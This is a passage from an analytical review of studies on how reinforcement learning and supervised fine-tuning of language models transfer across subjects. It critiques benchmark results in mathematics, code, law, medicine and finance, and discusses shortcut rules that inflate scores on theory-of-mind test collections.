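where C measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise along the way. If practice contains these situations in exactly the right proportions, C equals T. With an error rate of 2% and ten steps, the model then fails at most 20% of the time. If one of the situations is five times rarer in practice than it should be, C rises to 50 and the bound to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

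The first stage of the string experiment had poor coverage. The model practised each function on strings of 3 to 10 characters, but a function that brackets or doubles every character gives the next function a longer and stranger string. Every first-stage prompt also asked for a single function, which may have taught the model to apply one function and stop. If so, practice with pairs partly removed a habit that the first stage had created. One could check this by giving the original Llama model nested functions along with their code.

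The example answers in *RL Grokking Recipe* also make the Manufactoria result look less like the discovery of an algorithm. The failed answer from before training already contains a plan for a finite-state machine, a standard way to track how much of a pattern has matched so far, but it wrongly rejects the tape as soon as one colour does not fit. The successful answer uses the same method but returns to an earlier state and continues checking the tape. At least in this example, the model learned to carry out a textbook method correctly in an unfamiliar language.

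Coverage of problems can't be the whole explanation, though, because rejection fine-tuning on pairs reached only 15%. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that the training method matters because rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including wrong or irrelevant steps, whereas GRPO also discourages whatever is more common in failed answers to the same problem. In the string task, a model can sometimes ignore a function and still be right. For example, one function drops the last character only if the string has an odd length, so skipping it makes no difference when the length is even. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce skipping the function when the answer was still right, while GRPO would penalize it on problems where it led to a wrong answer.

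The two readings are compatible if coverage refers to operations rather than particular problems. There are 625 ways to choose two of the 25 functions in order and 390,625 ways to choose four, so as chains get longer, a training set soon cannot include every combination. The model did not need to see them all, because practice at passing one result to the next function carried over to functions it had never combined and, less reliably, to longer chains. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but the model learned something from combined problems that it had not learned from more single-function problems.

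How far trained skills carry over is less certain. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on Countdown carried over to larger problems and to arithmetic expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, object that the string problems exercise only one strategy, so success on them can't establish a general rule. In tests by He and colleagues, practice on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills absent from training, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree.

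## From mathematics and code to law, medicine and finance

In the string and bouncing-ball experiments, skills carried over between problems that a short program could generate and check. Questions about law, medicine and finance depend more on facts, long documents and judgement, so it is less obvious that practice at calculation or programming would help. *Breaking Barriers* found that it mostly did not help, but other researchers found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved a model in many other subjects. The results probably differ largely because the models started from different points.

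### Eighteen open models and their base models

*Breaking Barriers* first tests 18 open models that other developers had already trained by reinforcement learning, and compares each with its base model on 16 benchmarks. The models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and publicly disclosed training data. Four benchmarks test mathematics, seven test code, and five test what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), law (LegalBench), finance (FinBench) and checking statements against tables (TabFact).

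On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.4 points in mathematics and 1.7 points elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, trained on programming tasks, gained 30.1 points in code and lost 23.3 points elsewhere.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 lost accuracy in the subjects they had trained on. Outside those subjects, three models lost between 23 and 28 points, and without them the average would be a gain of 1.3 points. The median across all 18 models is still a loss of 2.5 points, so a small loss seems to be typical. The researchers capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off some models' reasoning before they reached an answer.

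### Whether Absolute Zero shows that the algorithm is to blame

*Breaking Barriers* argues that reinforcement learning itself, rather than overfitting to a large training set, causes the poor transfer. It cites the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, which it says trained on almost no data and still became better at code and worse at everything else.

The premise is doubtful. Absolute Zero needs almost no problems written by people because the model invents its own programming tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. The model therefore gets a great deal of practice, all of it on short programs. If homogeneous data were the cause of poor transfer, we would expect to see poor transfer after this kind of practice.

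The scores on individual benchmarks weaken the argument further. Scores rose on six of the nine benchmarks outside code, but the average fell because accuracy on LegalBench dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%, and LegalBench has so many questions that it outweighs the others. The base model's scores are also suspiciously low. It solved 0.5% of the simple programming problems in MBPP, while the smaller 3-billion-parameter base model solved 67.3%. The 7-billion-parameter base model probably failed to give its answers in the expected form, in which case much of the 30-point gain in code came from fixing that. A similar change in the form of its answers might explain the drop on LegalBench.

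The other two sizes do not show the same pattern. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 6.3 points in code and gained 2.6 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in both. The claim about the algorithm therefore rests on one model out of three, and the paper gives that model's loss as 23.3 points in one place and 38.8 in another. A proper test of the claim would change only the algorithm or only the data.

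### One small model trained on three subjects

The second part of *Breaking Barriers* is a controlled experiment. The researchers used GRPO to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked answers from R1. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive reasoning, each making a single pass through 40,000 problems. The table shows the average change in score for each group of benchmarks, in percentage points, with every benchmark in a group weighted equally.

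| Tests | Base model | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 benchmarks) | 63.8% | +2.9 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Code (7 benchmarks) | 21.3% | +1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge-intensive (5 benchmarks) | 53.0% | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Law: LegalBench | 58.6% | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Finance: FinBench | 52.0% | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
| Medicine: PubMedQA | 61.6% | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
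| Medicine: MedQA | 26.1% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| Tables: TabFact | 66.8% | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's results in code, but training on code did not improve its results in mathematics. Neither improved its overall results on the knowledge-intensive tests. Training on knowledge-intensive problems slightly improved its results in mathematics but made it worse at the knowledge-intensive tests.

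The losses in the third group come mostly from finance. On the four benchmarks other than FinBench, the average change was within one point of zero for all three models. Accuracy in law hardly changed, whatever the model was trained on. In medicine, all three models improved on PubMedQA, which supplies a research abstract to reason from, and got worse on MedQA, which relies on remembered facts. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses information but can't supply facts the model never learned. But a second mathematics run raised accuracy on MedQA to 30.8%, so the difference between the two benchmarks may be noise.

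### Structured and unstructured subjects

*Breaking Barriers* explains the pattern by the kind of reasoning each subject needs. It calls mathematics and code "structured" because their solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. Law, finance and medicine are "unstructured" because a solver has to interpret documents, weigh conflicting evidence and draw on knowledge of the world. On this view, mathematics and code share habits that transfer between them, while the unstructured subjects have no common method, so practice in one helps little with another. The researchers also suggest that unstructured reasoning contains most of the components of structured reasoning, which would explain why practice on knowledge-intensive problems helps with mathematics but not the reverse.

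To support this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark problems and GPT-4o label each step of Claude's reasoning by type, such as planning, calculation or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-intensive problems by 0.29, and code and knowledge-intensive problems by 0.69.

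These figures fit the transfer between subjects only loosely. Based on them, training on code should harm performance on knowledge-intensive tests more than training on mathematics does, but in the table it did less harm. Benchmarks within each group differed by 0.15 in mathematics, 0.14 in code and 0.19 in knowledge-intensive reasoning. The last figure is only slightly higher than the other two, which is weak support for the claim that the unstructured subjects have no common method.

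The evidence for transfer from unstructured to structured subjects is also weak. *Breaking Barriers* reports that existing models trained on unstructured subjects gained 21.4 points in mathematics, but only one of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, made a large gain. It rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024, a competition test. The study lists it as trained on instruction following, but Nvidia had also fine-tuned it on mathematics and code, which is a much more likely reason for the gain. The two models trained on finance did worse in mathematics on average than their base models.

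The finance models support the claim that unstructured subjects have little in common. After training on financial problems, Fino1-8B fell from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA and from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench. It also fell from 31.6% to 27.7% on FinBench, which covers its own subject, so something may have gone wrong in its training. In the controlled experiment, the training reward on knowledge-intensive problems rose by 71%, far more than in the other two subjects, while the test scores fell. The model was clearly learning to answer its practice questions, but little of what it learned applied to other knowledge-intensive questions.

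### Another algorithm, more passes and another base model

The researchers repeated the mathematics training with three changes. When they replaced GRPO with its variant DAPO, average scores rose 4.0 points in mathematics and fell 1.3 points elsewhere, compared with a rise of 3.1 and a fall of 1.8 originally. These averages weight each benchmark by its number of questions. Because the two algorithms are similar, this result provides little evidence about whether a very different one would transfer better.

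Training for longer widened the gap:

| Training steps | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 600 (one pass through the data) | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| 1,200 (two passes) | +4.7 | −1.5 |

The second pass barely raised scores in mathematics and lowered them by another half a point elsewhere. Because it reused the same 40,000 problems, it tested the effect of more training, not more data.

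The third change was to start from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and an average of 1.4 elsewhere. *Breaking Barriers* stresses that the gap is about 5 points, as it was for the Qwen model. But the Llama model did improve outside mathematics, though unevenly. It rose from 20.1% to 53.5% on MedQA and fell from 56.1% to 39.5% on MBPP. Such large swings after training on 40,000 mathematics problems suggest that training changed how the model presented its answers at least as much as what it could work out.

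Scores were also inconsistent between runs. Two versions of the Qwen model, each trained on one pass through the mathematics problems, scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The base model scored 84.2%, but every later run from it scored below 74%. The testing set-up probably changed between the earlier and later runs, and differences of one or two points between runs are weak evidence.

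### Better transfer from mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning by comparing it with SFT. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with each method on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used worked solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with only the final answers as supervision. The table gives the average over four benchmarks in each group.

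| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning: science, code, planning, medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Both methods improved mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, but SFT cut the scores on everyday tasks by more than half. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in over 20 existing open models. To compare them, they defined a Transferability Index:

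index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

On the index, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored +29.3 on everyday tasks and the SFT model scored −41.2. The raw scores are a safer guide, because relative gains become very large when a model starts near zero, which can make the index misleading. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored +741.5 on other reasoning tasks. Its score on one planning benchmark had risen from 10.7% to 69.3%, and it had improved little in mathematics, which made the index's denominator small.

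The very different starting models may explain why these results seem to conflict with *Breaking Barriers*. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained and did not yet answer questions reliably. All three kinds of mathematics training raised its planning score from about 11% to over 65%, which suggests it had mainly learned to finish its reasoning and state an answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to do this from R1's answers, so it had less to gain.

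The two studies agree better on medicine. In Huan and colleagues, the model's transfer from mathematics was strong overall, with gains of 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 11 on code after reinforcement learning. But its score on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

### Why it may matter whose answers a model learns from

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the main reason for the better transfer. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from another model or a much earlier version of itself. GRPO is on-policy, while ordinary SFT is off-policy. According to the paper, on-policy training transfers better whether the signal comes from rewards or supervision.

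Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. It compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model more than reinforcement learning does because it can strongly reinforce tokens the model would almost never choose. Suppose the model gives a token probability p. If a worked solution contains that token, SFT raises the token's score inside the network in proportion to 1 − p. When p = 0.001, the push is 0.999, close to the maximum. Reinforcement learning can reinforce the token only if the model chooses it, which happens with probability p. With an advantage of 1, the average push is therefore p(1 − p), or about 0.001. As a result, SFT changes the model most where the solution is least like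 what the model would have written, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how often the model does things it already does.

Measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. On prompts that test instruction following, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model trained on long reasoning produced 158 tokens whose rank differed from their rank under the base model, including many repetitions of "Wait". The model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 such tokens.

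Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in other ways too, such as learning from wrong answers. To separate these factors, *RL's Razor* (2025) compares two on-policy methods, which train the model on its own answers, with two off-policy methods on a set of science questions. In each pair, one method used only correct answers and the other also used wrong ones. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the off-policy methods while moving the model much less, so learning from its own answers mattered more than learning from mistakes. *RL's Razor* also found that the further training moves a model, measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more of its earlier abilities it loses.

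The answers used for fine-tuning have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers that the same models had written before training. This still damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the damage.

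These experiments explain why a model keeps its old abilities, but not why practice at mathematics should make it better at anything else. A model that hardly changes will keep most of what it knew about medicine without learning more.

### SFT with more passes or more answers

Two later studies found that SFT can transfer well too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, but they continued for eight passes. Scores in several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on code, but the model became less resistant to harmful requests.

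In one comparison, repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the number and size of training steps fixed, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on the science questions, while one trained on a single pass through 20,000 scored 46.8%. Eight passes through all 20,000, with larger steps, raised the score to 63.3%. The extra problems helped only when training repeated each one several times.

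Ren and colleagues also trained the model only on worked solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic game from the string experiment. Its accuracy rose to 53.0% on the science questions and 43.8% on code. Although the problems were all similar, the solutions came from a stronger model and were full of checking and backtracking, which are useful in many subjects. Weaker models trained on such long solutions tended to copy their length without getting the benefit.

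Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT far fewer answers to learn from than reinforcement learning. In their setting, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, used eight answers per problem and SFT used one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse. SFT came close to reinforcement learning when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the model had produced during reinforcement learning. It matched reinforcement learning with 138,000 answers, including the wrong ones, and did better still with a mixture of answers from two models.

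All these training sets drew on the same mathematics problems, but the larger sets had more solutions to each problem and more solution methods. Hou and colleagues used a model to label the methods and found 138. They report that rarer methods became more useful on the general tests as the data grew. So more data can help even without new problems, if the additional solutions show methods that would otherwise be rare in the training data.

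Most of the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result can't be credited to SFT alone. Some of the gap may also come from scoring. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and several of the SFT models scored about 1% on it. Random guessing would score far higher, so those models must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

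These replies and the earlier results are evidence against blaming poor transfer on reinforcement learning itself. Among models trained on the same mathematics problems, transfer ranged from poor to good depending on the starting model, the length of training and the variety of solutions.

### Six subjects with their own training data

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked which subjects need their own training data. They assembled GURU, 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and answering questions about tables. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested them on all six.

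The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on almost any of the subjects, but they improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training on problems of the same kind. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pretraining text, so the models already have the relevant abilities and any reinforcement learning brings them out. They suggest that the models have to learn something new for the other three.

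They did not measure how common each subject was in pretraining, and difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Even within mathematics and code, training on other subjects' data raised scores on the easier tests but raised them much less on the hardest. The smallest gains came on tests where the base models scored lowest, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. When a model almost never solves a kind of problem, it has little existing ability for training on other subjects to strengthen.

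Training on a mixture of all six subjects worked as well as training on the target subject alone, and sometimes better. But the mixture contained 18,000 problems, including the same 3,000 from the target subject, so the comparison shows that adding other subjects does no harm, not that a varied set beats an equally large set from one subject. *Breaking Barriers* kept the total at 40,000, with about 13,300 problems from each of its three groups. Its mixed model gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge-intensive tests. Most of the loss in mathematics came from MATH-500, the benchmark on which the testing set-up seems to have changed, so this result is also inconclusive.

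### Why harder problems can hurt transfer

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training only on hard problems works better. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either their whole mathematics collection or a version filtered for difficulty.

| Test | All problems | Filtered for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, hard) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
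| MATH-500 (mathematics, easier) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| HumanEval (code, easier) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (code, hard) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (tables, easier) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (tables, harder) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

The gain in mathematics is unsurprising because the filter removed easy problems that gave GRPO little to learn from. It also removed problems that a stronger model never solved or that seemed to have wrong answers, so cleaner data may have contributed to the gain.

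It is harder to explain why accuracy fell on HumanEval and HiTab, two easier tests in other subjects, partway through training on the filtered set. One possibility is that easy mathematics problems keep a model used to solving simple tasks simply, and that training on hard ones teaches it to treat every task like a competition problem. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend balancing the difficulty of the problems or including some data from the other subjects. Most of the evidence for harm comes from HumanEval, where the drop was 15 of 164 problems. The drop on HiTab was about 6 of 200.

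### Training on all six subjects at full scale

Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained both models on all of GURU and compared them with open models trained from the same base models on narrower data. Across 17 benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter GURU model averaged 43.3%, and the best comparison model averaged 35.4%. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 54.2% and 47.5%.

The GURU models had their largest advantage on subjects that the compared models had not been trained on. On Zebra puzzles, GURU-7B scored 39.4%, while none of the compared models of its size scored above 1%. In mathematics, the GURU models scored lower than the specialist models. On AIME 2024, GURU-32B scored 34.9%, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5%.

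Two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveBench, lie outside all six subjects, so they are the fairest test of whether varied training data helps a model with unfamiliar problems. GURU-7B came second of four models on LiveBench and third on IFEval. GURU-32B came first of three on both, though by only 0.2 points on IFEval. So at the smaller size, the wider training data helped mainly with the subjects it included.

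The larger model may have learned more general skills from the same data, but two benchmarks are too few to be sure. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either, and their developers already train them on many subjects and on tasks that use tools. These models are unlikely to have the same gaps as a model trained only on mathematics, but they may have similar gaps in subjects missing from their training.

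## High scores without the skill: theory-of-mind stories and shortcut tests

Theory-of-mind stories test the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. They contain nearly everything needed to answer, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from missing knowledge than it is on a medical question, where the model may lack a fact. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a model on three collections of these stories, separately and together. The model became much better at whichever collections it trained on, but no better at a fourth that it had not trained on.

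### Three collections and seven mixes

In the classic version of the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A first-order question asks where Sally will look for the marble. The answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally will look, and each further layer of belief adds one to the order.

HiToM builds its stories from templates in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave, and its questions go up to the fourth order. Sarangi and Salam kept fourth-order questions out of the main training sets. ExploreToM uses a search program to find sequences of events that existing models misunderstand, and a language model turns these into prose. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what the others said. Sarangi and Salam trained models on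 its two-choice belief questions.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a whole batch of problems. Each of the three collections supplied 900 training questions. The table gives accuracy for all seven possible combinations of the collections. The first row is the untrained model when asked to reason before answering.

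| Training | ExploreToM | FANToM | HiToM | OpenToM (never trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| HiToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% |
| HiToM, FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% |
| HiToM, ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% |
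| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% |

The questions in OpenToM are also about where people think objects are, but its stories are longer and were written by a language model. The average score was 59.9% after training on one collection, 60.0% after two and 59.4% after all three. With about 600 questions, the scores have a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so none of the mixes clearly changed the result. The largest mix had three times as many questions as a single collection, so neither more data nor more sources helped.

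Training on two collections may have limited the loss of accuracy on the third. For all three pairs, the model trained on both collections did better on the third than models trained on either one alone. On FANToM, for example, accuracy was 14.5% after training on ExploreToM, 18.5% after HiToM and 24.0% after both. That is still below the 27.0% before training, and differences this small could be due to chance.

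The skill did not even carry over to a new form of question about the same conversations. Some FANToM questions require listing everyone who knows a certain fact. The model trained on FANToM scored 91.5% on the two-choice questions but 40.9% on the list questions, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

### Harder questions became easier

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on HiToM questions of particular orders.

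| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Sarangi and Salam suspected that the high score in the last row, on fourth-order questions the model had never practised, came from a regularity in the templates rather than from generalization. A model that tracks beliefs should do worse on four layers than on one, as the untrained model mostly did.

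Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut that could produce high scores without theory of mind. A HiToM story reproduced by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, illustrates it. In the opening scene, Olivia moves a tangerine to a blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves next, then Oliver. Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves, and Avery moves it again. Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is? Someone reasoning properly would find the first of the four people in the question to leave, Chloe, and answer "the blue pantry". The shortcut is to consider only Oliver, the first person named in the question, and say where the tangerine was when he left, which gives the same answer.

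This rule answers 95% of HiToM questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. A model that had learned this rule would do best on the highest-order questions, as Sarangi and Salam's model did.

Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcut rules in eight collections of questions. They asked a language model to propose shortcuts from a sample of questions, turned each into a small program, and counted it if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points on other questions. They also checked for telltale wording. Four collections failed these checks, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. The rest ask about a container, and naming the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules answer about 87% of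 the questions correctly (0.58 × 98% + 0.42 × 72%) without using any information about what the characters believe.

The container rule may explain why training on ExploreToM lowered scores on FANToM. A model following the rule answers with the object's real location, but the true state of affairs is the wrong answer to a false-belief question. The untrained model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-choice question, so it probably already tended to answer with the true state of affairs.

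Shortcuts would also explain why adding collections to the training set did not help. Template sentences, prose and dialogue are easy to tell apart, so a model can learn a separate shortcut for each without learning a method that works on all three. Those shortcuts might all fail on OpenToM.

### Small models and cleaner stories

Lu and colleagues had earlier reported much better results from reinforcement learning on HiToM and ExploreToM. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions it had not practised. The gains extended to ToMi, another collection, where a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 47.8% to 80.2%. But ToMi also failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues, so this apparent transfer was between collections that all allow shortcuts.

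Lu and colleagues themselves doubted that the smaller models were reasoning about beliefs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 88% while its accuracy on HiToM nearly doubled, and SFT on answers without reasoning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. One of the 7-billion-parameter models kept writing out who had seen what. Lu and colleagues removed its conclusions and gave the rest of its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. So the larger model's reasoning contained useful information, but reasoning that followed the shortcut might have helped too.

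Zhong and colleagues had found no shortcuts in OpenToM. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Sarangi and Salam had used, on OpenToM, and its accuracy there rose from 46.4% to 89.1%. Its accuracy also rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. When they trained it only on first-order questions, its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. By contrast, reinforcement learning on ExploreToM had lowered the same model's score on HiToM from 43.6% to 35.3%.

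This suggests that a model can learn more from one collection without easy shortcuts than from three collections with them. The comparison is imperfect because Zhong and colleagues tested the two trained models on different collections. The gain on ToMATO was small, and the larger gain was on ExploreToM, where a high score is weak evidence of the skill. Still, the result is some evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn something general about beliefs from reinforcement learning.

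### The Oracle Performance Gap

Shortcuts are harder to spot in mathematics problems than in stories built from templates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose an indirect check. Most benchmarks come in two parts, a training split and a test split. Chen and colleagues train one copy of a model on the training split and another, the "oracle", directly on the test split. They then give both copies the test:

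Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's score − standard model's score) / oracle's score.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DeepScaler combines several sets of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of training split | Whole training split | Test split (oracle) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
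| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

A gap near zero means that the model does as well on new problems as it would have done after practising on them. A shortcut can produce this result, because the two splits come from the same source. A rule like "name the last container mentioned" would work equally well on both halves of ExploreToM and leave no gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems from the same source is no longer enough to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning has a general method.

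That conclusion is right, but the gap is weak evidence for it. The oracle scored only 74% on MATH after training on the test problems, so it had not memorized them and its score is not a true upper limit. GRPO may teach a model little about individual problems, and the gap would then be small on any benchmark. Chen and colleagues contrast this with SFT, where the gaps were about 5% to 36%. But the 7-billion-parameter SFT oracle scored 64.2% on the MATH test, less than the model scored before fine-tuning, so it is a poor standard of comparison.

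Comparing the columns for 10% and 100% of the training split is a more direct test of whether extra data of the same kind helps. Training on ten times as many problems added less than half a percentage point on MATH and DeepScaler. The extra problems added about 2 points to a gain of 21 on HeadQA and accounted for nearly all of a 3-point gain on GSM8K.

### Difficulty, distance and false premises

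Chen and colleagues also ran three tests to measure things that ordinary test scores do not. For the difficulty test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels and trained a separate model on each level. The five 7-billion-parameter models had similar averages across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On level 5 problems, however, the model trained on level 1 scored 52%, compared with 64% for the model trained on level 5.

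The second figure is for problems the model had practised on. On a separate test, apparently with 40 new problems per level, the same comparison gave 50.0% and 52.5%, a difference of one problem. Training on harder problems helped a 3-billion-parameter model more. It solved 22.5% of the new level 5 problems before training, 32.5% after training on level 1 and 47.5% after training on level 5, without getting worse at level 1. Chen and colleagues used scores on this same test to choose which version of each model to report, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

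The distribution test used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The models trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster and were tested on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 percentage points on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80, so training may not have done any harm on distant problems. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the benefit fades as problems become less like those used in training.

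In the counterfactual test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems to state a false rule and ask for the answer that follows from it. One problem says that subtraction comes before multiplication and asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under this rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The tested model multiplied first, as usual, and answered 1. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on rewritten ones for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

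Chen and colleagues go too far in taking this as definitive evidence that the model recites what it has memorized and does not reason flexibly, since the larger model did apply the false rule in about four cases out of ten. They also give no scores for the models before reinforcement learning. Ordinary arithmetic in the pretraining text could produce the same mistake, so the test does not show that reinforcement learning caused it or made it worse.

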